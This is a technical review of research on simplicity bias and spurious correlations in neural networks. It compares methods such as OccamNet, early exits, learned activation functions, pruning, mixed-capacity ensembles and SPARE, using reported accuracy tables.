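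Nam and colleagues' method also lost its advantage in a later test. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and measured 56.9% accuracy on BAR with ordinary training and 56.0% with Nam and colleagues' method. Pretraining and tuning can therefore change accuracy on BAR by more than the 1.3 points that separate OccamNet from ResNet-18.

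Shrestha and colleagues tuned their settings for Biased MNIST and COCO-on-Places on validation images in which the spurious features no longer predicted the label. Someone who doesn't know what the spurious features are can't build such a set. Shrestha and colleagues had warned in their 2021 study that tuning on the test distribution can produce methods that appear to work but fail in use.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how well methods perform without this information by choosing each method's settings on validation data with the same biases as the training data. One method they tested, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly and then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 44.5%, no better than the 44.9% of ordinary training. The best settings would have made it about 1.36 times as high. The researchers list OccamNet among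 the methods that need group labels for validation, but they did not test it.

OccamNet may be less sensitive to this than some rival methods. Changing the starting threshold for its gates altered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on Biased MNIST and COCO-on-Places. However, Shrestha and colleagues recommend leaving some settings fixed, and they chose two of those by tuning on COCO-on-Places. Nobody has shown how well OccamNet performs if a user chooses every setting on biased data.

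### Later tests of early exits

No independent group appears to have published a replication of OccamNet, on these datasets or at a larger scale. Later studies have instead tested parts of the idea.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested whether earlier layers give a better basis for prediction than the last layer. They took networks that others had already trained, froze them and fitted a linear classifier to each layer using the original biased training data. They then compared the worst-group accuracy of the last layer with that of the best earlier one.

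| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

MultiCelebA is a version of the CelebA face dataset with more than one spurious feature. The networks are ResNets trained without early exits or map suppression. A shallower classifier can therefore reduce reliance on spurious features without the rest of OccamNet's design.

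However, the best layer was not always very early. For Waterbirds, the seventh of eight layers reached 86.7%, and for CelebA, the fifth reached 80.6%. Uselis and Oh chose the layer using validation data that differed from the training data, so their method has the same tuning problem as OccamNet.

The advantage of earlier layers also depends on the data used to fit the classifier. A classifier fitted to data from the shifted distribution scored 94.0% using the seventh layer of the Waterbirds network and 93.9% using the eighth, which is the last. The last layer therefore still contained enough information about the birds, but a classifier trained on biased data did not use it well. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is too specialized to the training data, possibly because the network memorized the exceptions. The differences between layers were smaller in vision transformers. With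 plentiful shifted data, their best earlier layer beat the last by 1.1 points on coloured digits, compared with 16.8 for ResNets, and was 0.2 points worse than the last on one dataset of corrupted photographs.

A network with early exits also needs a rule for when to stop, and such rules become less reliable when the data change. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (Mehra, Seto and colleagues, 2022) tested networks with six exits on corrupted versions of small photographs. If the network stopped at the first exit that classified each image correctly, accuracy would be at least 10 points higher than at the last exit. But this requires knowing the right answer, and it counts an image as correct if any of the six exits is right. With practical rules, such as stopping when the network is confident enough, the improvement was only about 1 point.

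Mehra and colleagues found that the exits' confidence no longer matched their accuracy on corrupted images. Many images left at an early exit when a later one would have classified them correctly. Corruption is a different problem from a spurious feature, but OccamNet's gate failed in a similar way on COCO-on-Places.

Shrestha and colleagues suggested applying dynamic exits to transformers. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues did so in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), using four Llama language models on eight tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text. Before each question, they gave the model worked examples, some of which had wrong labels. With wrong examples, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined, so stopping early often gave better answers than using the full network.

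Their method stops at the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model answers again without the examples. They choose the threshold on a separate calibration set so that the expected loss from using the examples stays below a chosen limit. On most tasks, some thresholds improved accuracy when the examples were wrong while keeping at least 95% of the benefit from correct ones. This supports the idea that later layers can add reliance on misleading cues. However, these cues were in the prompt, whereas a spurious feature affects the weights during training, including those of the early layers.

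Theory has also begun to address early exits. In *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive limits on the difference between a network's error on a sample and its error on new data. For a fixed exit rule, one of their bounds is

L ≤ L̂ + √((H(D) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Here L̂ is the error on n examples, L is the expected error on new ones, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. H(D) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy of the exit depths, where pₖ is the share of examples that leave at exit k. It is zero if all examples use the same exit. The formula has no term for the size of the network, so it cannot hold in general when the n examples are the training data, which a large network can memorize. Guo and colleagues compute their bounds on separate data.

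OccamNet's exit shares on Biased MNIST (59.8%, 26.9% and 13.3%) give an entropy, H(D), of 0.93. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a difference of 2.1 percentage points between training and test performance, compared with 2.0 for a network with one exit. The entropy therefore has almost no effect at this sample size, and the small effect it has favours a single exit. The theoretical case for early exits comes from another result in the same work, which shows that the number of examples needed grows with the average depth used rather than the maximum depth. In a test on CIFAR-10, the difference between training and test performance was 3.8 points at full depth and 1.8 points when most images left early.

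These results assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old, so, like Madhow and Wang's guarantee for large networks, they do not rule out reliance on a spurious feature.

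## What happens when simplicity bias is made stronger or weaker

OccamNet changes several parts of a network at once, so its results cannot isolate the effect of simplicity bias. Several studies since 2024 have tested this effect more directly by keeping the network's size fixed and changing only the strength of the bias, mostly by altering the activation function. In some, a stronger simplicity bias increased reliance on a spurious feature, but in another it was associated with better accuracy on shifted data.

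### A multiplier before each activation

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues placed a constant α in front of every activation function φ, so that each layer computes

x ← φ(α(Wx + b))

where W and b are the layer's weights and biases. The network's capacity stays the same, because rescaling W and b can undo any change in α. Its preference does change: with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, a larger α raises complexity just as larger weights do.

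The task is a regression, so the network outputs a number instead of a class. Each input is an image of a handwritten digit with an extra column of pixels that are all the same shade of grey. (Teney and colleagues call the shade a colour and the task Colored-MNIST.) The label is the digit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a seven has a label of about 0.78. The shade has the same value as the label, except in 3% of the training images, where it is random. The shade is the spurious feature, and it is very simple because the label is proportional to it. Reading the digit takes a more complex function.

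Two test sets separate the features. In one, the digit still determines the label and the shade is random, and in the other these roles are swapped. Teney and colleagues trained small networks (two layers, 64 units wide) with different activation functions and values of α.

Networks with a small α, which prefer low complexity, learned the shade most easily. Performance on the digit peaked at an intermediate α, where Teney and colleagues say the network's preferred complexity best matches that of the digit task. It fell beyond that peak, most steeply for sine networks, whose complexity before training also rises fastest with α. Weakening the simplicity bias therefore helped networks learn the digit only up to a point, and those with the highest preferred complexity did poorly on both the digit and the shade.

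"Accuracy" here is 1 minus the mean absolute error. Teney and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as chance, but a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.72 on the digit test, and one that followed the random shade perfectly would score about 0.64. A network could therefore gain eight points by ignoring the shade, without learning anything about the digits. The multiplier also increases the effect of each training step, since any change in W is multiplied by α. The researchers divided the learning rate by α to compensate in later tests on tabular data, but they used a single learning rate for the digits, so part of the effect there could come from optimization.

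### Learning the activation function

A multiplier only stretches or compresses an existing activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues searched for a new one for each task. They described the function as a linear spline, a chain of straight segments that joins about 50 points spaced evenly between −5 and 5. The height of each point is adjustable, so the spline can imitate a ReLU, a wave or something jagged. The search uses two nested loops:

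1. The inner loop starts from new random weights and trains a network on part of the data, with the activation function fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the trained network's loss on validation data and adjusts the heights to reduce it. The inner loop then starts again with new weights and a new split of the data.

At the end, the researchers freeze the spline and use it to train a new network in the ordinary way. Earlier methods usually trained the activation function together with the weights, which can tailor it to one network. The restarts in the inner loop prevent this tailoring.

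To measure complexity, they used total variation, which adds up how far a network's output f moves along a straight path between two training examples:

TV(f) ≈ average over paths of |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

Before adding up the changes in output along a path, the researchers subtracted the straight line between the outputs at its two ends, so a linear function scores zero. For example, if the outputs are 0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, they differ from the line by 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0, and the total variation of these differences is 2. The researchers averaged this score over 200 paths of 100 points each. The results closely tracked the Fourier measure from *Neural Redshift*.

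On ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. The simplicity bias of ReLU networks seems close to ideal for these tasks. It was less suitable when the same images were used for regression, where the network had to output the class number. On photographs of house numbers, a learned function raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1%. The networks that did better on regression were also more complex. However, a function learned on one dataset could reduce accuracy on another, as when the one learned on CIFAR-10 photographs lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 57.6%.

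To study shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues used Shah and colleagues' collages of a digit and a photograph, extended to ten classes. A ReLU network with one hidden layer scored 10%, which is chance, on collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. They then learned two activation functions, one using validation collages in which only the photograph was informative and the other using collages in which only the digit was. Each function made a new network rely more on the corresponding half, although the training collages were the same and both halves predicted the label. A change in structure alone can therefore alter which feature a network uses.

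The validation set determined the direction of the shift. On an ordinary regression task with images of clothing, it made little difference: an activation function tuned on the training loss reached 56.7%, compared with 57.2% for one tuned on validation data and 53.1% for ReLU. On the collages, however, the training labels give no reason to favour the photograph, so someone had to know that the digit was the feature to avoid. The validation set was also used to decide when to stop training, because with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple feature.

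The best accuracy on the photographs was still below that of a network trained on data in which only the photographs predicted the labels. The shift was clearer with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, and less distinct when house numbers replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs. The search optimizes accuracy rather than a particular complexity, and Teney and colleagues report the collage results as accuracies, so the evidence that a higher preferred complexity caused the shift is indirect and comes mostly from their other tasks.

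### Smoother activations in CLIP models

The networks in these experiments were tiny and trained from scratch. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, modified CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained on a very large collection of images and captions. In two ResNets, with 50 and 101 layers, they replaced ReLU with BetaReLU:

f(x) = 0.5 · σ(βx/(1 − β)) · x + 0.5 · (1 − β) · log(1 + exp(x/(1 − β)))

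where σ is the sigmoid function. As β approaches 1, this becomes an ordinary ReLU. A smaller β rounds off the corner at zero. At β = 0.7, for example, the output at x = 0 is about 0.10 instead of 0.

This activation comes from *Curvature Tuning* (2025), which adjusted β in already trained networks. The average relative improvement was 1.68% for ResNet-18 and 1.96% for ResNet-50. Most of it came from using networks on datasets they weren't trained on. A ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits improved from 45.0% to 47.7% on CIFAR-10, but no ResNet-18 gained more than 0.08 points on the dataset it was trained on.

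BetaReLU does not fit CLIP's vision transformer, so Chang and colleagues multiplied the scale of its layer normalizations by a factor γₛ instead. Values above 1 should make the function more complex, and values below 1 simpler. They then fine-tuned all three models, and measured simplicity bias as follows:

1. Take two images from different classes and split each into low, middle and high frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes of colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail.
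2. Gradually blend one frequency band of the second image into the first, leaving the other bands unchanged.
3. Add up the changes in the model's score for the class along the way, and divide by the distance between the two bands.
4. Average over many pairs, then divide the result for low frequencies by the result for high frequencies.

A higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity counts as a stronger simplicity bias. For the 50-layer ResNet, the ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.42 at β = 0.6. Sensitivity to low frequencies barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22, while sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33.

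The table compares each unmodified model with a version with a stronger simplicity bias. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels to raise the model's loss.

| Fine-tuned model | Frequency ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 41.2% |
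| ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101, β = 1 | 0.57 | 96.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.7% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, γₛ = 1 | 3.18 | 98.1% | 93.9% | 89.1% | 21.7% |
| Vision transformer, γₛ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 94.7% | 89.3% | 17.3% |

A stronger simplicity bias was associated with slightly higher accuracy on both newer test sets but much lower accuracy under attack. Weakening the transformer's simplicity bias, with γₛ = 1.5, raised its accuracy under attack to 32.5%. These results agree with Shah and colleagues' argument that a network that ignores complex features is easier to attack.

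As in *Neural Redshift*, a larger change did not always give better results. On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, the 50-layer ResNet averaged 79.7% at β = 1, 81.3% at β = 0.8 and 78.6% at β = 0.7. The transformer did best on these images when left unchanged. The best setting also varied between models on the same data. Without fine-tuning, BetaReLU raised the 50-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 73.5%, but no setting improved the 101-layer ResNet.

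### Did the shifted data contain spurious features?

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are poor tests of shortcut learning. Their creators collected them to resemble the original test set and did not try to make a feature that predicted the label in training misleading. Accuracy can fall on them because the images are harder or less typical. The gains are also small. The ResNet-50's 2.1-point gain on CIFAR-10.1 amounts to 42 more correct answers on 2,000 images, and Chang and colleagues don't report how much these accuracies vary between training runs.

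They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, which comes closer. Its shifted test set comes from cameras absent from the training data. Each camera has a fixed background and photographs some species more than others, so the background could act as a spurious feature. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed and mistaken identifications.

| Model | Setting | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
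|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | β = 1 | 42.5 | 27.4 |
| | β = 0.9 | 46.2 | 27.0 |
| | β = 0.8 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1 | 44.4 | 27.5 |
| | β = 0.9 | 48.0 | 30.9 |
| | β = 0.8 | 47.5 | 27.8 |
| Vision transformer | γₛ = 1.1 | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| | γₛ = 1 | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| | γₛ = 0.9 | 44.3 | 26.6 |

These scores show no steady trend on the new cameras. The transformer improved by almost two points whether its bias became stronger or weaker. At β = 0.9, the setting with the best average, the ResNet-50 gained 3.7 points on familiar cameras and lost 0.4 on new ones. A network that had stopped relying on backgrounds should instead lose points on familiar cameras and gain them on new ones. The scores also combine animals photographed against their usual background with the rest, so they can't directly measure how much a network relies on the background.

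It is also unclear how far the functions themselves became simpler. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues warn against confusing the frequencies in an image with those of the function a network computes. A high-frequency image has sharp edges, while the output of a high-frequency function changes often between similar images. Chang and colleagues' ratio describes a model's response to image frequencies. When they adapted total variation to the same models, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for the ResNet-50 at every β. They conclude that total variation is too coarse, because the response to low frequencies dominates it. Another possibility is that the overall complexity of the function hardly changed.

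The difference matters for spurious features because many backgrounds, such as open water or sky, consist largely of low frequencies. A model that is less sensitive to fine detail could lose some information that distinguishes one bird from another and still recognize the water.

### The same network with a different optimizer

Dragutinović and colleagues varied the bias by training the same architecture on the same images with either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Muon. In a simple linear network, gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions have the same strength, and a simplified version learns all the features at the same speed. The researchers describe this as a loss of simplicity bias.

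They then varied the brightness of the spurious pixel in their digit images. On images that contained only the digit, the SGD network reached a higher peak accuracy when the pixel had been faint, and the Muon network did when it had been bright. A faint pixel is a weaker feature than the digit, so SGD learns the digit first. A bright pixel is a stronger feature, so SGD favors it over the digit, while Muon learns both. The same change in bias therefore helped or hurt depending on which feature was stronger.

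Peak accuracy is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. To know when to stop, a user would need images without the spurious pixel, which is the same kind of information used to learn the activation functions.

A second experiment shows that a weaker bias can hurt generalization even when there is no spurious feature. A linear network had to turn the numbers 1 to 4 into four fixed vectors. There were seven input formats and seven outputs, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other combinations, because it had found the shared rule. The network trained with the simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 and failed on the rest. Its shared layer was large enough to memorize each combination separately.

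### Transformers for different tasks

If the best level of complexity depends on the task, a single architecture may not suit many tasks at once. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this with small transformers. They replaced the GELU activations, and in some versions the softmax function in the attention layers, with splines. The nested loops of their earlier method would have been too slow, so they worked in two stages:

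1. Train several copies of the model in parallel, each with its own random weights but all with the same splines. Most of the data adjusts the weights, and a held-out part, such as 20%, adjusts the splines.
2. Freeze the splines, and train a new model from scratch on the same task or a different one.

The first group of tasks consisted of eight short algorithmic problems, such as adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and copying a sequence. The optimized models learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as a standard transformer, and their results varied less between random seeds. Almost all of the benefit came from the activation functions, not the attention layers.

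In the copying task, as with the collages, the researchers used held-out data to indicate which kind of solution they wanted. They trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, optimized the splines on sequences of up to 15, and tested on 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely at lengths not included in its training. A known method of encoding positions helped a little, and the learned splines did better but still didn't solve the problem.

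These improvements rarely carried over to other tasks. The splines learned for addition helped with addition in reversed digit order, but many combinations of splines and task did worse than a standard transformer. The 2025 study found much better transfer among 22 algorithmic tasks, where a single shared activation function averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. This may be because those tasks were all alike, each combining two symbols into one, while the eight tasks in the 2026 study had little in common.

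On text and computer code, the gains were small but transferred well. In a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters trained on web text, the validation loss fell from 3.72 to 3.68. In models trained on simple children's stories, accuracy mostly changed by less than one percentage point, and the gains were largest early in training. Standard transformers thus appear much closer to the best available bias for language than for algorithms. Teney and colleagues did not test spurious features, and they judged the splines by learning speed and accuracy, not by the complexity of the functions. Their results still point to a risk in building in more simplicity, because a preference tuned to one task can make a network worse at another.

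### Why the results point in different directions

| Study and change | Competing features | Effect of a stronger simplicity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues, activation multiplier | Shade of grey (spurious), digit (core) | More reliance on the shade, and a digit score that peaks at medium complexity |
| Teney and colleagues, learned activation | Digit (simple), photograph (complex) | The ReLU network ignores the photograph |
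| Dragutinović and colleagues, optimizer | Pixel (spurious), digit (core) | Better with a faint pixel, worse with a bright one |
| Chang and colleagues, smoother activation or smaller scale | None identified | Slightly better on new CIFAR-10 images, mixed on wildlife, worse under attack |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. In the first two experiments, the researchers deliberately made the unwanted feature the simpler one, so strengthening the preference for simplicity could only push the network towards it. Dragutinović and colleagues could reverse the result because the brightness of their pixel determined which feature came first. The newer CIFAR-10 images have no such competing features, so a stronger bias may help there just by reducing overfitting to unhelpful detail.

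The effect also depends on where the network starts. If performance peaks at some intermediate complexity, lowering complexity helps a network above the peak and harms one below it. A small ReLU network on the collages starts far too low to use the photographs. Fine-tuned CLIP models may start slightly too high for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and contain little useful fine detail. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why smaller adjustments worked best on the wildlife photographs, which are larger and more intricate.

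Finally, the studies changed different things under the name "simplicity bias". The multiplier altered the complexity of random functions, BetaReLU mainly reduced sensitivity to fine image detail, and the change of optimizer altered the order of learning. A network can become simpler in one of these respects and not in the others. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the strength of one architectural bias and, independently, which of the two features is simpler, and none of these studies did both.

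## Capacity limits, and using a weak model to detect spurious features

Changing an activation function or an optimizer alters which functions a network tends to learn, but not which ones it can represent. A designer can also restrict capacity by training a smaller network or removing weights. In principle, this could leave the network with too little capacity to memorize the examples that contradict a spurious feature. Other methods use simplicity in the opposite way, by training a deliberately weak model to learn the spurious feature and the main model to learn something else.

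### Smaller networks with reweighted groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size on two tasks. They trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96 to predict hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature and blond men are the rarest group. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from a fixed, pretrained network. They divided each example's weight in the loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups counted equally.

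| Task | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had lower average error, so the usual way of choosing a model would have favoured them. Small models did better on the worst group only with the reweighted loss. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why ordinary training does little to reduce reliance on a spurious feature. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and test loss, so some reliance can reduce errors on data from the same source as the training data.

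Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect of size by memorization. A small model can't memorize the rare examples, which now carry a lot of weight, so it has to find a pattern that works for every group. A large model can reach zero training error however the examples are weighted. In the linear case, the weighting then has no effect on the final classifier, and the model's inductive bias determines which features it relies on. Sagawa and colleagues argue that this bias favours memorizing as few examples as possible.

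Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, of which 10% are bias-conflicting. The core feature consists of 100 very noisy measurements of the label, and the spurious feature consists of 100 much cleaner measurements of the spurious attribute. Even the sum of all the core measurements points to the wrong label about 16% of the time, so a model that uses the core feature has to memorize roughly 480 examples, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the 300 bias-conflicting ones. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. When the groups were the same size, large models did better than small ones.

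Both features in this simulation are equally easy to compute, so a preference for simpler features can't explain the result. The result depends instead on the number of exceptions. Description length would also increase with the number of exceptions, because stating them takes bits.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on an unlimited supply of artificial examples, so the networks never saw the same example twice and couldn't memorize exceptions. The networks took longer to learn the core feature when a simpler spurious feature was present, but they eventually learned it perfectly, even when the two features agreed in 99% of the examples.

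For the same reason, Sagawa and colleagues tried a different remedy. They discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of the CelebA training images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network with reweighting. High capacity was therefore harmless once relying on the spurious feature no longer reduced the number of examples the network had to memorize. Both remedies need a group label for every training image.

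Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, kept the full dataset and changed the model's preference instead. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the internal features of a trained network. Among the probes that separate the training data, the usual fitting procedure tends towards the one that minimizes

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

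where λₖ is the variance of the data along direction k and vₖ measures how much the probe relies on that direction. A direction with a variance of 25 is thus 25 times as cheap to use as one with a variance of 1. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this discount.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening in a version of Sagawa and colleagues' setting, with a spurious feature five times as large as the core feature and 90% bias-aligned examples. In the limit of many examples and even more noise coordinates, their formula implies the core feature adds about 0.97 to a typical example's score and the spurious feature only 0.02. But the formula assumes the two features are equally noisy. If the spurious feature is less noisy, as in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, it keeps that advantage after whitening. Holstege and colleagues also cite earlier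 evidence that whitening can harm generalization.

### Removing weights from a trained network

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about capacity in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on the CelebA hair-colour task and pruned it during training by gradually removing the weights closest to zero. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the network mistakenly labelled men blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

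These are relative increases, and the rate for men started at only 0.93%. The table converts them to error rates.

| Group | Error, full network | Error, 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Men who are not blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Women who are not blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Pruning mostly harms accuracy on blond people of either gender. The error rate rises by about 5 points for blond men, who remain the worst group, and by almost 8 for blond women. Pruning therefore hurts accuracy on the rarer label, but these figures don't clearly show that it makes the network rely more on gender. They do support Hooker and colleagues' broader conclusion that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare kinds of example to preserve overall performance. Hooker and colleagues also compared 30 pruned networks with 30 full ones, and found that images with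 rare attributes were overrepresented among those on which the two sets of networks disagreed.

The two studies are compatible because they used different losses. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, so under ordinary training a network short of capacity can get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' reweighting makes the same images count for a quarter of the loss, so a small network that gets them wrong has a high loss. Hooker and colleagues describe no such reweighting. Their full network misclassified 62.7% of blond men, close to the error of Sagawa and colleagues' large networks.

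*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), however, reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias, given suitable pruning and further training. But averages can hide added bias. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), one pruning method shifted a Llama language model's gender-bias score by 53 points for one subgroup, while the overall score changed much less.

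### Transformers and convolutional networks

Networks of the same size can also differ in structure. Some earlier work concluded that vision transformers rely less on spurious features than convolutional networks do. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with eight networks of 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet, and used the same search over training settings for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over 16 runs.

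| Convolutional network | Worst group | Transformer | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 51.9% | Swin | 52.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 47.7% | DeiT | 51.5% |
| BiT | 42.4% | ViT | 43.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | Hiera | 43.6% |

The best network of each type scored about the same, and scores varied much more within each type. A recent transformer would have beaten a ResNet-50 by 17 points, but most of that advantage disappears when it is compared with a modern convolutional network. Pretraining also matters. DeiT and ViT share an architecture and differ only in how their developers trained them on ImageNet, yet their scores differ by almost 8 points. Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier comparison was between transformers with elaborate pretraining and a convolutional network without it.

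### Mixed-capacity ensembles

If weak models tend to learn spurious features first, a weak model can help to find them. OccamNet's first exit, which exaggerates the bias in the data, works partly on this principle. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, made it the whole method. They train a small model and a large one together:

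1. Both models see each example and give class probabilities, f_low and f_high.
2. The ensemble multiplies these probabilities together with the overall frequency of each class, p, and rescales the result to add up to 1.
3. The loss is the ensemble's error plus 0.2 times the small model's own error. The extra term makes it cheaper to put simple patterns in the small model.
4. At test time, the user discards the small model and predicts with the large one.

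For example, the small model might learn that the answer to a question about the colour of grass is usually "green". The ensemble then already gets most such questions right, so the method uses gradient starvation to leave the large model little to gain from learning the same rule.

Some overlap could remain, so Clark and colleagues require the last layer of each model to give the best predictions possible from that model's features alone. If both models use the same cue, the ensemble then counts it twice. Suppose two classes are equally common and a cue is right 80% of the time. Multiplying the two models' predictions gives 0.64 for the class the cue indicates and 0.04 for the other, which is 94% confidence from a cue that is right only 80% of the time. Training reduces this overconfidence by removing the cue from one of the models.

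The table gives accuracy on test sets where the spurious feature is misleading. For the last column, the researchers knew the spurious feature and built the weak model by hand to use only that feature.

| Task | Ordinary training | Mixed capacity | Known spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Questions about images | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
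| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Animals with misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

The gain on questions about images was measured with an extra step, which rules out answers to which the small model assigns almost no probability. Without this step, accuracy was 66.1%. On questions like those in training, the method lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 74.0%, as expected when a model stops using a helpful cue.

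The small model has to be weak enough that it learns little beyond the spurious feature. Clark and colleagues also tried training it alone first, then freezing it and training the large model alongside it. This always worked badly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the small model had learned much more than the spurious feature and the large model then avoided valid rules as well. Two models of equal capacity also did badly. For the animal photographs, the small model was a branch from an 18-layer ResNet. Branching after the first residual block worked best, branching after the second worked slightly less well, and branching after the third did harm. So the features a network can compute partway through are not all spurious, and how deep the branch should be depends on the data.

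### Separating examples early in training

SPARE uses an early stage of training as the weak model. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* derives the method from an analysis of the first training steps, when a network behaves almost like a linear model. In this phase, the contributions of the two features to the output for class c grow in proportion to

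core: ‖v_c‖² · n_c/n

spurious: ‖v_s‖² · (n_c,s − n_c′,s)/n

Here ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the strengths of the features, n is the number of examples and n_c is the number in class c. Class c has n_c,s examples with the spurious feature s, and the other class, c′, has n_c′,s.

Suppose there are two classes of 500 images each, 95% of the images are bias-aligned, and both features have strength 1. The core feature contributes 0.5 and the spurious feature contributes (475 − 25)/1,000 = 0.45. The score for the correct class then grows in proportion to their sum, 0.95, for a bias-aligned image, where the features agree, and to their difference, 0.05, for a bias-conflicting image, where they disagree. Apart from noise, the outputs fall into two well-separated groups.

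SPARE therefore trains a network for one or two passes through the data and clusters its outputs within each class. It then continues with training in which images in smaller clusters have a higher probability of being sampled. In its basic form, an image's probability is inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. With clusters of 475 and 25 images, each bias-conflicting image is 19 times as likely to be sampled as a bias-aligned one, so the two groups appear equally often.

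The next table gives worst-group accuracy. Like SPARE, Just Train Twice trains without group labels, while group DRO uses them.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

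UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object next to the car. Just Train Twice found too few of the bias-conflicting images and had to weight them heavily, which reduced reliance on one spurious feature but increased reliance on the other. SPARE mostly avoided this trade-off because its clusters were more accurate.

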